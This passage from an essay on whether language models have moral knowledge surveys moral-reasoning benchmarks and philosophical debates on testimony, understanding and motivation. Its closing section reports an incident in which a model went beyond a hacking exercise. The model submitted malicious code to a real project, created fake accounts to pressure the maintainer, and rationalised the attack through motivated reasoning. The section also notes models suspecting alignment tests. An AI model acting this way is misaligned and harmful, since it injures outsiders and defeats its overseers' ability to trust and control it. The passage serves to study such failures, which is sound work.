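Researchers have to question models to find out whether they reach sensible verdicts, and they generally use models that have been trained further with ratings and rewards. The results therefore can't show how much of the models' performance comes from text and how much from the later training.

Many older tests compare a model's verdicts with people's. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that models score close to the maximum on some of these tests, and that the questions may have leaked into the training text. *MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning instead. Its 1,000 dilemmas come with 23,018 criteria written by 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy. One criterion might require an answer to mention a particular person's interests, and another might penalise it for recommending something illegal. Each criterion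 has a weight from −3 to +3, and another language model checks which ones an answer meets.

The researchers scored the written-out thinking of 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 500 of the dilemmas. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about logically weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for the second figure, but its scores for the 14 models average 47.9%.) In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to link students' reliance on the tutor to their weaker independent thinking, and so to their worse tournament results. Models' performance on maths and coding tests did not predict their performance on these dilemmas.

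Those scores look less poor when compared with people's. The researchers asked experts to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas, and their answers scored 0.53 out of 1. Other experts argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55. The similar scores support the claim that the criteria don't favour one verdict, but they also mean that a high score doesn't show that a verdict is right.

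Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underrates the models. The philosophers had listed everything a good answer should consider, while the models had to write an ordinary answer that nobody would expect to include everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task. For 100 of the dilemmas, models wrote their own lists of criteria, and a language model checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them:

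| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score for the model's ordinary answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

The models' output also included points that the philosophers had left out. Many of these were advice about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, but others were more substantial. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, deception or manipulation came up 185 times in points found only in the models' output, and 23 times in points that only the philosophers made.

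Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did almost as well at listing points as models with far greater general capability. Either moral considerations are easy to learn from text, as Zhu and Lazar think, or a long list makes it easy to match most of what a philosopher might say. The differences between models are much clearer in their ordinary answers. Knowing that autonomy and safety both matter in a care home is also not enough to decide which matters more in a particular case.

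Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of them for breaking the test's instructions and proposed more general wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. Under the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria do seem to have combined several demands. But the revision relied on language models to judge which criteria were unfair to language models, and the revised test barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 on it, and the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B scored 89.5.

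Zhu and Lazar suggest that models get most of their moral concepts from pretraining, and later training affects how they select and organise those concepts in an answer. This fits what Yu and colleagues found inside models, but neither study directly tests a base model's verdicts.

### Cases the models cannot have read

A model that answers a published dilemma well may have already read the dilemma and other people's answers to it. Psychologists had the same worry about human subjects, so they invented acts for them to judge.

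A newly worded dilemma may still resemble ones that a model has read about. *CORDA* (2026) includes some original dilemmas among its 90, but its categories include a surgeon who could sacrifice one patient to save five and an overcrowded lifeboat, both of which philosophers have discussed for decades. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses 100 scenarios written by the experimenter, many of them based on equally famous sources. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the MoralChoice collection because its dilemmas are less familiar than trolley problems, but MoralChoice has been public since 2023, so later models may have read it too.

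Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on six models, all trained further after pretraining. The first collected answers about 12 published cases from each model and from members of the public. The answers covered which features of a case mattered, how much and why, what the right conclusion was, and what other information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without having to judge the cases. No model did significantly worse than the public in any of these areas, and four of the six did better at identifying the features that mattered.

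For the second experiment, the researchers took stories from an unpublished database, so the stories could not have been in the models' training data. They also removed morally loaded words such as "steal" and hid the important facts among irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models were significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered. A judge would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's about 45% and DeepSeek's about 47%, according to the statistical estimates. None of the models was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

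The researchers changed two things at once, so either the unfamiliar stories or the irrelevant details could have caused the drop. But if the models had relied on remembered answers, their reasons and conclusions should have got worse too. The human standard was also fairly high, because the researchers picked the best of several people's answers to each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, perhaps because expertise doesn't help with everyday dilemmas or because untrained judges don't reward it.

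All six models date from early 2025 or before. Even the newest models in Zhu and Lazar's study, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the most capable, so current models may be better at noticing what matters.

*Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have a related weakness, in that they often react to openly harmful words but miss implied harm. In the paper's example, a model may reject a call to shoot immigrants but accept a suggestion that people donate a boat so immigrants can go home. A care-home log that mentions yoghurt, one crushed tablet and a quiet night also contains no openly harmful words, so a model could miss any harm it implies.

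### How easily do the verdicts change?

A moral judgement isn't much use as a guide to action if an irrelevant remark can reverse it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested whether such remarks changed the answers of nine models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones by choosing between two options. It then answered again with a note claiming, without giving reasons, that experts or most other people favoured the option the researchers had picked. The experiment produced 972,000 responses across all variations.

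The researchers counted how often a note made a model abandon a correct answer, and how often it made the model correct a wrong one. For the moral questions, "correct" meant agreeing with the labels in a widely used collection called ETHICS. These are the averages for the most forceful notes:

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct before any note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
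| Correct answers abandoned | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Average ratio of corrections to abandonments | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Each ratio is the average of the individual models' ratios. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can tell good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

The first row suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the models' answers may have no connection with the labels. With two options, guessing would produce a score like 50.3%, and no model scored above 53.4%. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the ones marked correct are a random half of all its answers, so it should abandon them as often as the others, and the ratio should be about 1. The researchers got a similar ratio, 0.94, on questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, but models can agree with each other without agreeing with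 the labels.

The low accuracy is odd. Kilov and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which language models had already beaten people on ethics datasets, though rewording a question could reverse the models' verdicts. The format of Kim and Flanigan's questions may have made the labels hard to match, so their study is weak evidence that models can't tell good moral advice from bad.

It is better evidence that some models give up their moral answers very easily. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68% of its correct answers because of a note that contained no argument, although GPT-4o abandoned only 13% and Llama-3.1-70B 10%. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised the average share of correct answers they abandoned from 37% to 51%. In most of the moral cases the researchers examined, the model had worked the note's claim into its reasoning. Telling models not to conform to outside opinion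 cut the average to 16%, but it cut the share of wrong answers they corrected by almost as much. That would be a problem for a robot that learns from a mentor, since it has to accept good advice as well as resist bad advice.

Irrelevant details can also change a model's verdict, even when nobody recommends an answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested models on dilemmas with unrelated text added in front. Some had an obvious answer, such as one about whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim. According to Zhu and Lazar, emotional distractors could shift judgements by more than 30% even in cases like these. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, the psychologists who ran the ferry experiment, found that models also have a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing, and that rephrasing a yes-or-no question can reverse a model's decision.

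People have similar weaknesses, including outcome bias, and a stray remark can change their minds too. But thousands of copies of the same model could make the same mistake on the same day, which would affect many more decisions than one person's mistake.

### Recall or generalisation?

A sceptic can argue that none of this amounts to judging new cases, because people have written about so many moral situations that almost any test resembles something in the training text. On this view, the model finds the most similar discussion and repeats its conclusion. That would explain why rewording a question can change the answer, and why models struggle when no words like "steal" mark the important facts. The model would have the same problem as the errand robot, but with many more examples to draw on.

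However, a model that only matched wording should have failed more completely on Kilov and colleagues' unpublished stories. Reblitz-Richardson's probes, trained on short, plain statements and then tested on the longer dilemmas, provide some further evidence. For every foundation, the probe's direction ranked the moral text above its neutral partner more than 95% of the time. The threshold for calling a text "moral" carried over much less well for authority and loyalty, so the model's representation of moral concerns seems general, but not perfectly so.

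A judgement can also be sound when it rests on resemblance to earlier cases. The care worker who learned a rule from three hidden tablets was right about the custard because she had picked the resemblance that mattered. The evidence suggests that language models can often do the same when a description makes clear that somebody was deceived or hurt. They are less reliable when they have to notice the deception or harm themselves. A model might object if the night worker asks whether it may trick a resident who has refused the sedative, but not if she only asks it to add one crushed tablet to the yoghurt in room 12.

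## Does a correct verdict given in advance amount to knowledge?

Suppose the night worker asks a language model whether she may hide the sedative, and it correctly answers no before the resident eats. On the minimal account of knowledge, the model knows this only if its answer isn't right by accident. Stricter accounts may also require that the knower would judge similar cases correctly, can see why the act is wrong, or is prepared to answer for the verdict, though people don't always meet these conditions either.

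### Right answers and the competence behind them

In a road-map published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance, giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* explains the road-map with the example of a student who passes an exam by copying from a neighbour, without knowing the subject. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the distinction to Noam Chomsky's work on language. We can usually infer that a person who speaks grammatically knows the language, but we can't infer moral competence in the same way from a language model's acceptable moral answer.

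An acceptable answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned about the case or reproduced patterns from its training text. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026) that nobody yet has tests for the capacity people assume models have when they call them moral experts. The paper proposes several kinds of test.

One kind of test uses cases that models are unlikely to have read about and could easily misjudge. For example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The son would then raise his own half-sibling, which sounds like incest, but the moral considerations are different. A model that condemns the donation as incest may only be reacting to words that usually appear near "forbidden".

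Another kind of test changes one detail at a time. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if the deception is for a surprise party, so a competent judge's verdict should take the party into account but not the day of the week. The researchers also want evaluators to vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

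The errand robot that learned only from noticed thefts fails this test because its estimate changes when the hall is empty. Language models pass some versions of the test and fail others. People also fail some, such as when they think worse of a surgeon's decision because the patient happened to die.

Tests only show what answers a model gives, so a good enough imitation of moral knowledge would pass them too. But a hospital has to test a nurse's competence in much the same way. If a model's verdict on cases nobody had written about changed whenever consent changed and never with the day of the week, it would be hard to say what the imitation lacked.

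A more serious difficulty is that the evaluators have to know which details matter. Everyone agrees that the day of the week is morally irrelevant, but whether it is worse to deceive an old person than a young one is itself a moral question, and cultures may answer it differently. Haas and colleagues think the world may need an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) instead proposes measuring competence by structural conditions, without a human standard and before anyone decides which values a model should have. Such a test could expose an inconsistent model, but a model that consistently defended slavery might still score well.

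May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, warn that existing evaluations may not adequately assess the moral reasoning models need to give moral advice or make ethical decisions on their own.

### Must a moral agent always reach a verdict?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, asks for more than reliability. He thinks a moral agent must be able to reach a decision in every situation, and in time to act on it. He argues that a machine which infers its moral principles from data can't guarantee this:

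1. To judge an act, the machine runs a program that checks whether the act has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether it is consistent with the machine's earlier moral commitments.
2. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem.
3. So nobody can build a "Moral Checking Machine" that tells in advance, with certainty, whether the machine will reach a decision.
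4. An agent that might fail to decide is not a moral agent.

In his example, a military drone has locked on to an airbase when civilians gather next to it. The drone starts to reconsider the strike. If its calculation never ends, it strikes the base without having decided to.

Turing proved that no checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. For any proposed checker, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stopping if the checker predicts that it won't. But a drone's engineers need only a checker that works for their drone, and Turing's proof doesn't rule that out. Anybody can tell, for example, that a program which counts to ten and then stops will stop. Passamonti accepts that the drone may be able to compute many of its decisions, but he is wrong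 to treat the lack of a universal checker as though it prevented certainty about this particular machine.

The engineers could also give the drone a time limit, so that it aborts the mission if it hasn't decided within two seconds. A program with a working time limit always stops. Language models already have something similar, because they do a limited amount of calculation for each word and their developers can cap the number of words. Passamonti could reply that running out of time isn't a moral decision. But deciding beforehand to hold fire when in doubt seems to be a good moral decision, and his own human operator hands doubtful cases to a senior officer.

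Passamonti says that a human operator would always decide, but people sometimes freeze. If a computer could in principle simulate what brains do, Turing's theorem applies to people as well, and his argument would imply that there are no moral agents. To avoid that conclusion, he would have to show that brains do something no computer could, and he doesn't try. The theorem also applies to programs with handwritten rules, although he leaves open whether such machines could do better.

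His most useful point is that engineers can't easily inspect what a machine has learned from data, so they may not know in which situations it will fail. That is a good reason for testing and safe defaults, but not for denying that the machine knows anything, since a doctor who can never make up her mind about euthanasia still knows that she mustn't rob her patients.

### Lucky in one's teachers

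In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and withdrew it the same day. Tay had posted both that feminism was a cancer and that it loved feminism. Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that the good remark was no better founded than the bad one, because Tay was following its data in both cases. Olson extends this argument to every system that learns norms only from evidence about what people say and do. On this view, if such a system has a true moral belief, it is only because it happened to learn from the right people.

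People can learn some norms only from others, such as the rule that a meeting requires a business suit. There is no deeper truth about suits that someone could get right by luck. But Olson thinks an agent should grasp certain basic moral norms, such as the norm against harming others, without relying on testimony. An agent with these principles could take a troll's message as evidence of what the troll thinks, but not of what is right. Olson reserves "normative knowledge" for verdicts correctly grounded in such principles.

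Olson proposes a test based on the questions that Turiel put to children. Engineers first train a system on acts with the correct labels, for example that you shouldn't hit people with a bat. Then they train it on the opposite labels, along with odd exceptions such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop, and ask about the acts again. To pass, the system should change its answers about conventions but not about morality, whereas one that only copies its data will change both.

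Most four-year-olds say that pushing would still be wrong if the principal allowed it, so children seem to do better. But the experimenter only asks them to imagine the principal's permission. Olson's second round of training is more like a second upbringing, with years of praise for pushing. Many people who grew up among slave owners came to think slavery was right, and Olson doesn't insist that people would pass the same test. The worry is that a machine can easily be given millions of bad examples, while giving a person that many could take lifetimes.

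The risk that retraining could destroy a machine's moral beliefs is a good reason to want machines whose morals are hard to corrupt, but it doesn't show that those beliefs aren't knowledge now. A head injury could destroy someone's knowledge of geometry, but she still has that knowledge until then.

The child has one advantage over a robot that learns only from a nurse's ratings. Even if her teachers tell her that pushing is fine, she can still hear the other child cry. But this check misses wrongs that don't make the victim cry out, such as a hidden sedative, and if natural selection gave her a dislike of crying, she was lucky to inherit it. A language model has a different check, because its training text includes accounts from victims as well as from their oppressors, but something still has to make it give the right accounts more weight.

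Olson also considers the objection that installing moral principles in a machine would still leave it dependent on luck, because it would accept them on its engineers' word, which is as much testimony as what people say on Twitter. Olson replies that very abstract principles depend less on one society's outlook, but takes the objection seriously and wants more work on morally autonomous machines.

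Not every kind of luck prevents knowledge. A woman who happens to look out of the window and see a burglary is lucky to see it, but she knows that it happened. Having good parents could be luck of this kind. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) discusses a more worrying case. Eleanor asks a generally reliable friend whether eating meat is wrong, and believes her when she says yes. Thoughtful people disagree about this, and an equally reliable friend could easily have said no. Even if Eleanor's belief is true, it depends on whom she happened to ask.

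By that standard, luck is a problem for a language model's verdict on eating meat but not for its verdict on robbing patients, because almost any large sample of modern writing would teach it the same thing about robbery. But agreement isn't enough, because large samples from some past societies would have taught it quite consistently that slavery was acceptable. Widespread agreement protects a belief from luck only if people agree partly because the belief is true.

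### Taking someone's word for it

If nobody can come to know that an act is wrong by being told, a robot can't gain moral knowledge by asking a mentor, and a language model can't gain it by learning from text. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) describes why many philosophers find such reliance odd. Few people object to taking a friend's word that animals can suffer. But if the friend says that eating them is wrong and gives no reasons, it seems important for an adult to make up her own mind. Hills calls such a verdict "pure moral testimony."

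One explanation for why people refuse to take a friend's word on a moral question is that there is no moral knowledge to pass on. Hills replies that people who refuse usually still make moral judgements, but want to make them themselves. Another explanation is that moral knowledge is a skill, like swimming, which nobody can learn by being told. Being kind without being patronising may be such a skill, but a person can still learn from someone else that she ought to be kind. A third explanation is that moral experts can be hard to identify. But a learner needs only somebody who is right about the question at hand, and she has similar reasons to doubt her own judgement.

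Sliwa thinks that nothing is wrong with moral testimony as such. In one example, Tom and Sara wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's richer parents for more money towards their wedding. They would gain from a yes, so they sensibly ask a friend who wouldn't. Sliwa compares learning to recognise unfairness with learning to read X-rays, since some people have had more practice than others. In another example, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save her. This is disturbing because he doesn't already know the answer, but given that he doesn't, phoning somebody is the best thing he can do.

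Trusting someone also needn't mean believing everything they say. Sliwa points out that if a good doctor recommended cyanide for a headache, a sensible patient would weigh the advice against what she knew about cyanide. A robot that gave up a correct verdict whenever a confident person contradicted it would lack this safeguard.

Hills and Sliwa therefore agree that one person can learn from another *that* an act is wrong. If they are right, a robot could learn this from a reliable nurse, at least if a stored verdict counts as a belief. A pretrained language model is a stranger case because its training text contains a wide range of conflicting moral testimony, including that of slaveholders and abolitionists, and the model does not yet consistently favor one source over another.

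### Knowing why

Hills thinks that what testimony usually can't provide is moral understanding, meaning a grasp of why an act is wrong. She analyses this as six abilities, which a care worker might show as follows:

| Ability | In the care home |
| --- | --- |
| Follow someone else's explanation | A nurse says that the resident has capacity and has refused, and the worker sees why that matters |
| Explain it in her own words | She explains it to a new colleague |
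| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Told only about the refusal, she concludes that hiding the tablet is wrong |
| Do the same in a similar case | Told that a competent man has refused an injection, she concludes that nobody should give it to him while he sleeps |
| Supply the reason for the conclusion | Told only that hiding the tablet is wrong, she works out that it is because of the refusal |
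| Supply the reason in a similar case | Told only that the injection would be wrong, she works out why |

A worker who has only heard that the yoghurt is off limits may know that hiding the tablet there is wrong, but not whether she may hide it in the soup. Hills also thinks that understanding matters for the moral worth of an action. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone has told him it is right, and not because of what makes it right. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her distinction between being a moral compass and merely having access to one. The second description fits a robot that has to ask the nurse every time.

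A reward-trained robot might have the third and fourth abilities if it had learned to represent consent, but it can't follow or give an explanation. A language model can exercise all six abilities in writing, quite possibly better than the night worker.

Critics doubt that a system grasps the reasons for a verdict just because it can produce the words. Freire and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very clever octopus learns to predict the messages two stranded people exchange by listening to them. It can impersonate one of them for a while, but it fails when a good answer depends on connecting the words with circumstances it has never observed. But Freire and colleagues also describe a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered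 that representation, the model's behaviour changed. So learning to predict symbols can produce a working model of what the symbols are about, although a board game is much simpler than a care home.

A practical check is to remove the refusal from the story and see whether the verdict changes. If the model's output gives the resident's refusal as the reason that hiding the tablet is wrong, but condemns this just as firmly when she has asked for it, the refusal wasn't the reason for the verdict. Some people would fail a similar check, such as those who condemn the brother and sister for having sex but can't say why. On Hills's account, they might still know that it is wrong without understanding why.

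*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* rejects Hills's six abilities as too narrow. It argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills can't explain why first-hand experience matters to it. A woman who has found a tablet hidden in her own food may notice the next deception sooner than someone who explains consent well. On this view, a language model that explains consent well but misses the deception in a care-home log lacks some of the understanding that matters most.

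### Can anyone learn moral sensitivity from examples?

That kind of noticing is central to Graff's *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024). Graff draws on philosophers influenced by Aristotle, including John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, who think that judging well requires moral sensitivity. This is a practical skill of recognising what matters morally in a situation, and it cannot be reduced to a code of rules. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make a similar argument against autonomous weapons, denying that a computational procedure can replace moral judgement.

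One reply is that modern systems don't depend on written rules. Nobody can write down rules for recognising a friend's face, yet neural networks learn to recognise faces from examples. A trained network is in a sense a code, but it consists of millions or billions of numbers that no person could follow as a rule. Even if morality doesn't fit into a handbook, some computation might still capture it.

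Graff answers that any set of examples fits many rules, and that people learn the right lesson from moral examples because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. A new care worker who sees three hidden tablets thinks of deception rather than dairy products, partly because she knows what it is like to be deceived. A machine that has never been hungry, embarrassed or lied to might generalise differently. Language models make mistakes when nobody labels the important facts, which is some evidence for this. But human writing records a lot about how people live, and how much a learner can pick up from it is an empirical question, so Graff's argument gives a reason to expect gaps but doesn't prove that they are permanent.

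Graff concludes that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence but may be usable in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less. The CQC's rules on hidden medicine look like a good candidate because they are close to a checklist, but deciding whether a frightened resident who spits out a tablet has "actively refused" it may take some sensitivity.

Purves and colleagues also object that a weapon couldn't make decisions for the right reasons, even if its decisions were as good as a person's, or better. Suppose a drone calls off a strike because a child has appeared. On their view, the child's presence causes the drone to turn back, but the drone doesn't do so for the child's sake.

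The strength of the objection depends on what acting for a reason requires. If it requires caring about the child or being conscious of her, present machines probably don't do it. If it requires only that the machine represents the child and that this representation changes the decision as it should, a machine could do it. In either case, the objection is about the moral quality of an action rather than what the agent knows. A soldier who spares the child only to avoid a court martial acts for a poor reason, but he may still know that killing her would be wrong.

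### Answering for the verdict

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that moral judgement is tied to the person who makes it. In his example, Adam must decide whether to continue treatment for his father, who is in a coma. If treatment stops, his father will die and his organs could save three people. If it continues, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its recommendation and sleeps soundly. Sparrow sees nothing shallow in Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, or Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about his car, but he thinks Adam has hardly thought at all. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision, and he can't pass it on to the app.

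Sparrow argues that moral advice gets its weight from the adviser's life. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has faced the same choice and banal when printed on a tea towel. People can stand behind their words because others can judge their sincerity from their faces and histories, and can hold them to account. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow can hardly imagine guilt blighting a machine's existence or forgiveness transforming it. He concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, and that their moral advice is worth no more than a book's.

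According to *A moral Turing test*, participants were less likely to agree with a moral justification if they believed that an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. But they had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in especially difficult moral cases they favoured the machine's. Sparrow could say that they were right to discount justifications that don't come from a person. They may also simply have been prejudiced, since their beliefs about the source were often mistaken.

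Adam's case may seem so bad partly because the question is difficult and the patient is his father. The app looks better if the night worker asks whether she may trick a competent resident into taking a drug, and it answers that she may not because the resident has refused. It would be better if she hadn't needed to ask, but she can check the reason herself, and it would be foolish to ignore it just because it came from an app rather than a person.

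Sparrow agrees that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that nobody can make a decision right just by approving of it. This makes it hard for him to deny that a source without a life story could reliably give true answers. He denies that anyone can calculate the reliability of moral advice, but Sliwa's comparison with X-rays suggests that people sometimes can, at least where they can check the verdicts by other means. Sparrow's account is more convincing about responsibility. If the worker follows a wrong verdict from the app, she can't leave the app to apologise to the resident. That is a reason for her not to hand over the decision, but the app's verdict could still be knowledge, just as a nurse who couldn't feel remorse could still know that the resident had refused.

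## Do systems that judge an act wrong refrain from it?

A machine can judge an act wrong and still do it, as a person can. A night worker might agree at a staff meeting that nobody should hide a tablet from a resident who has refused it, and then hide one early the next morning. Her verdict was correct, she gave it in advance, and it may well have been knowledge, but it didn't guide what she did. To find this gap in a machine, researchers have to compare its answers about an act with what it does when it gets the chance.

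### Must a moral judgement motivate?

Some philosophers would doubt that the night worker meant what she said. R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that accepting "I ought not to do this" means accepting a command to oneself, so a person who sincerely accepts it will obey it if she can. If she doesn't, she may have been using "wrong" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean only that people call such acts wrong. Philosophers call the general view that sincere moral judgement brings motivation "motivational internalism". Many later internalists make a weaker claim than Hare did, and accept that tiredness or fear can outweigh the motivation. Externalists such as David Brink reply that there could be an amoralist, who knows which acts are wrong and doesn't care.

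In 2003 Adina Roskies proposed a real example of people who make moral judgements that don't motivate them. Some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, answer moral questions much as anyone else would but behave badly in their own lives. An internalist can say that these people still use moral words but no longer make moral judgements. If Hare is right, a system could do what it sincerely judged wrong only if it was unable to stop itself, and the question would be whether machines make moral judgements at all.

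People also act against judgements they seem to care about, which philosophers call weakness of will. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that this happens. He thinks someone who chooses the worse option has misjudged it because its pleasures are close at hand. Aristotle thought a person can have knowledge without using it, as when she is asleep or drunk. She may still say the right words, but he compares them to an actor's lines. Donald Davidson (1970) allowed that someone can weigh everything she knows, conclude that it would be better not to do something, and do it anyway.

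### A model that answers one way and acts another

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed and did no real-world harm.

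The attack doesn't seem to have been a one-off. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the task from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. Three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise, so it might have been mistaken about the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet.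 Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 correctly began to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds. But it still prepared or attempted an attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, and Mythos 5 carried on in only 3 of 25 runs. They reasonably find those 3 runs concerning, but the prohibition usually stopped the model, whereas information that a real person would suffer had not. Mythos 5's answers took account of the victim, but its conduct depended much more on whether somebody had prohibited the act. Most young children, by contrast, still object to pushing after the principal allows it.

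Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The six included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Anthropic models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked, though perhaps partly because it suspected a test. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

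This isn't quite weakness of will. The model answered and attacked in separate continuations of one summary, so it may not have considered the harm in the run where it attacked. The researchers also asked about harm and permission, not about whether the attack was wrong, and an agent could accept that an act is harmful without condemning it.

### Talking oneself into it

W. K. Clifford's essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe. He persuades himself that it will survive another voyage because it has survived many, sends it out full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. He never decides to drown anyone, but Clifford considers him guilty and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

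Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 did something similar, which they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often treated his use of AI coding tools as a sign he was part of the exercise, though plenty of real programmers use them. Every bad argument they observed supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

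In about a sixth of its answers, Mythos 5 used its correct judgment that attacking strangers is wrong as evidence that the maintainer wasn't a stranger. It reasoned that responsible designers would never authorise such an attack. A night worker could similarly reason that the home would never let her trick a resident who had capacity, so this resident must lack it.

Mythos 5's view of the facts also shifted as it worked. In the runs with all 16 additions, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn, and it answered more and more often that he was simulated, though the evidence didn't support this.

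To see how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar temptation:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
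| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult, so it might stop less often when attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of bounds or harmful, which looks more like refraining from an act because it judged the act wrong.

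However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

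### Siding with the grader

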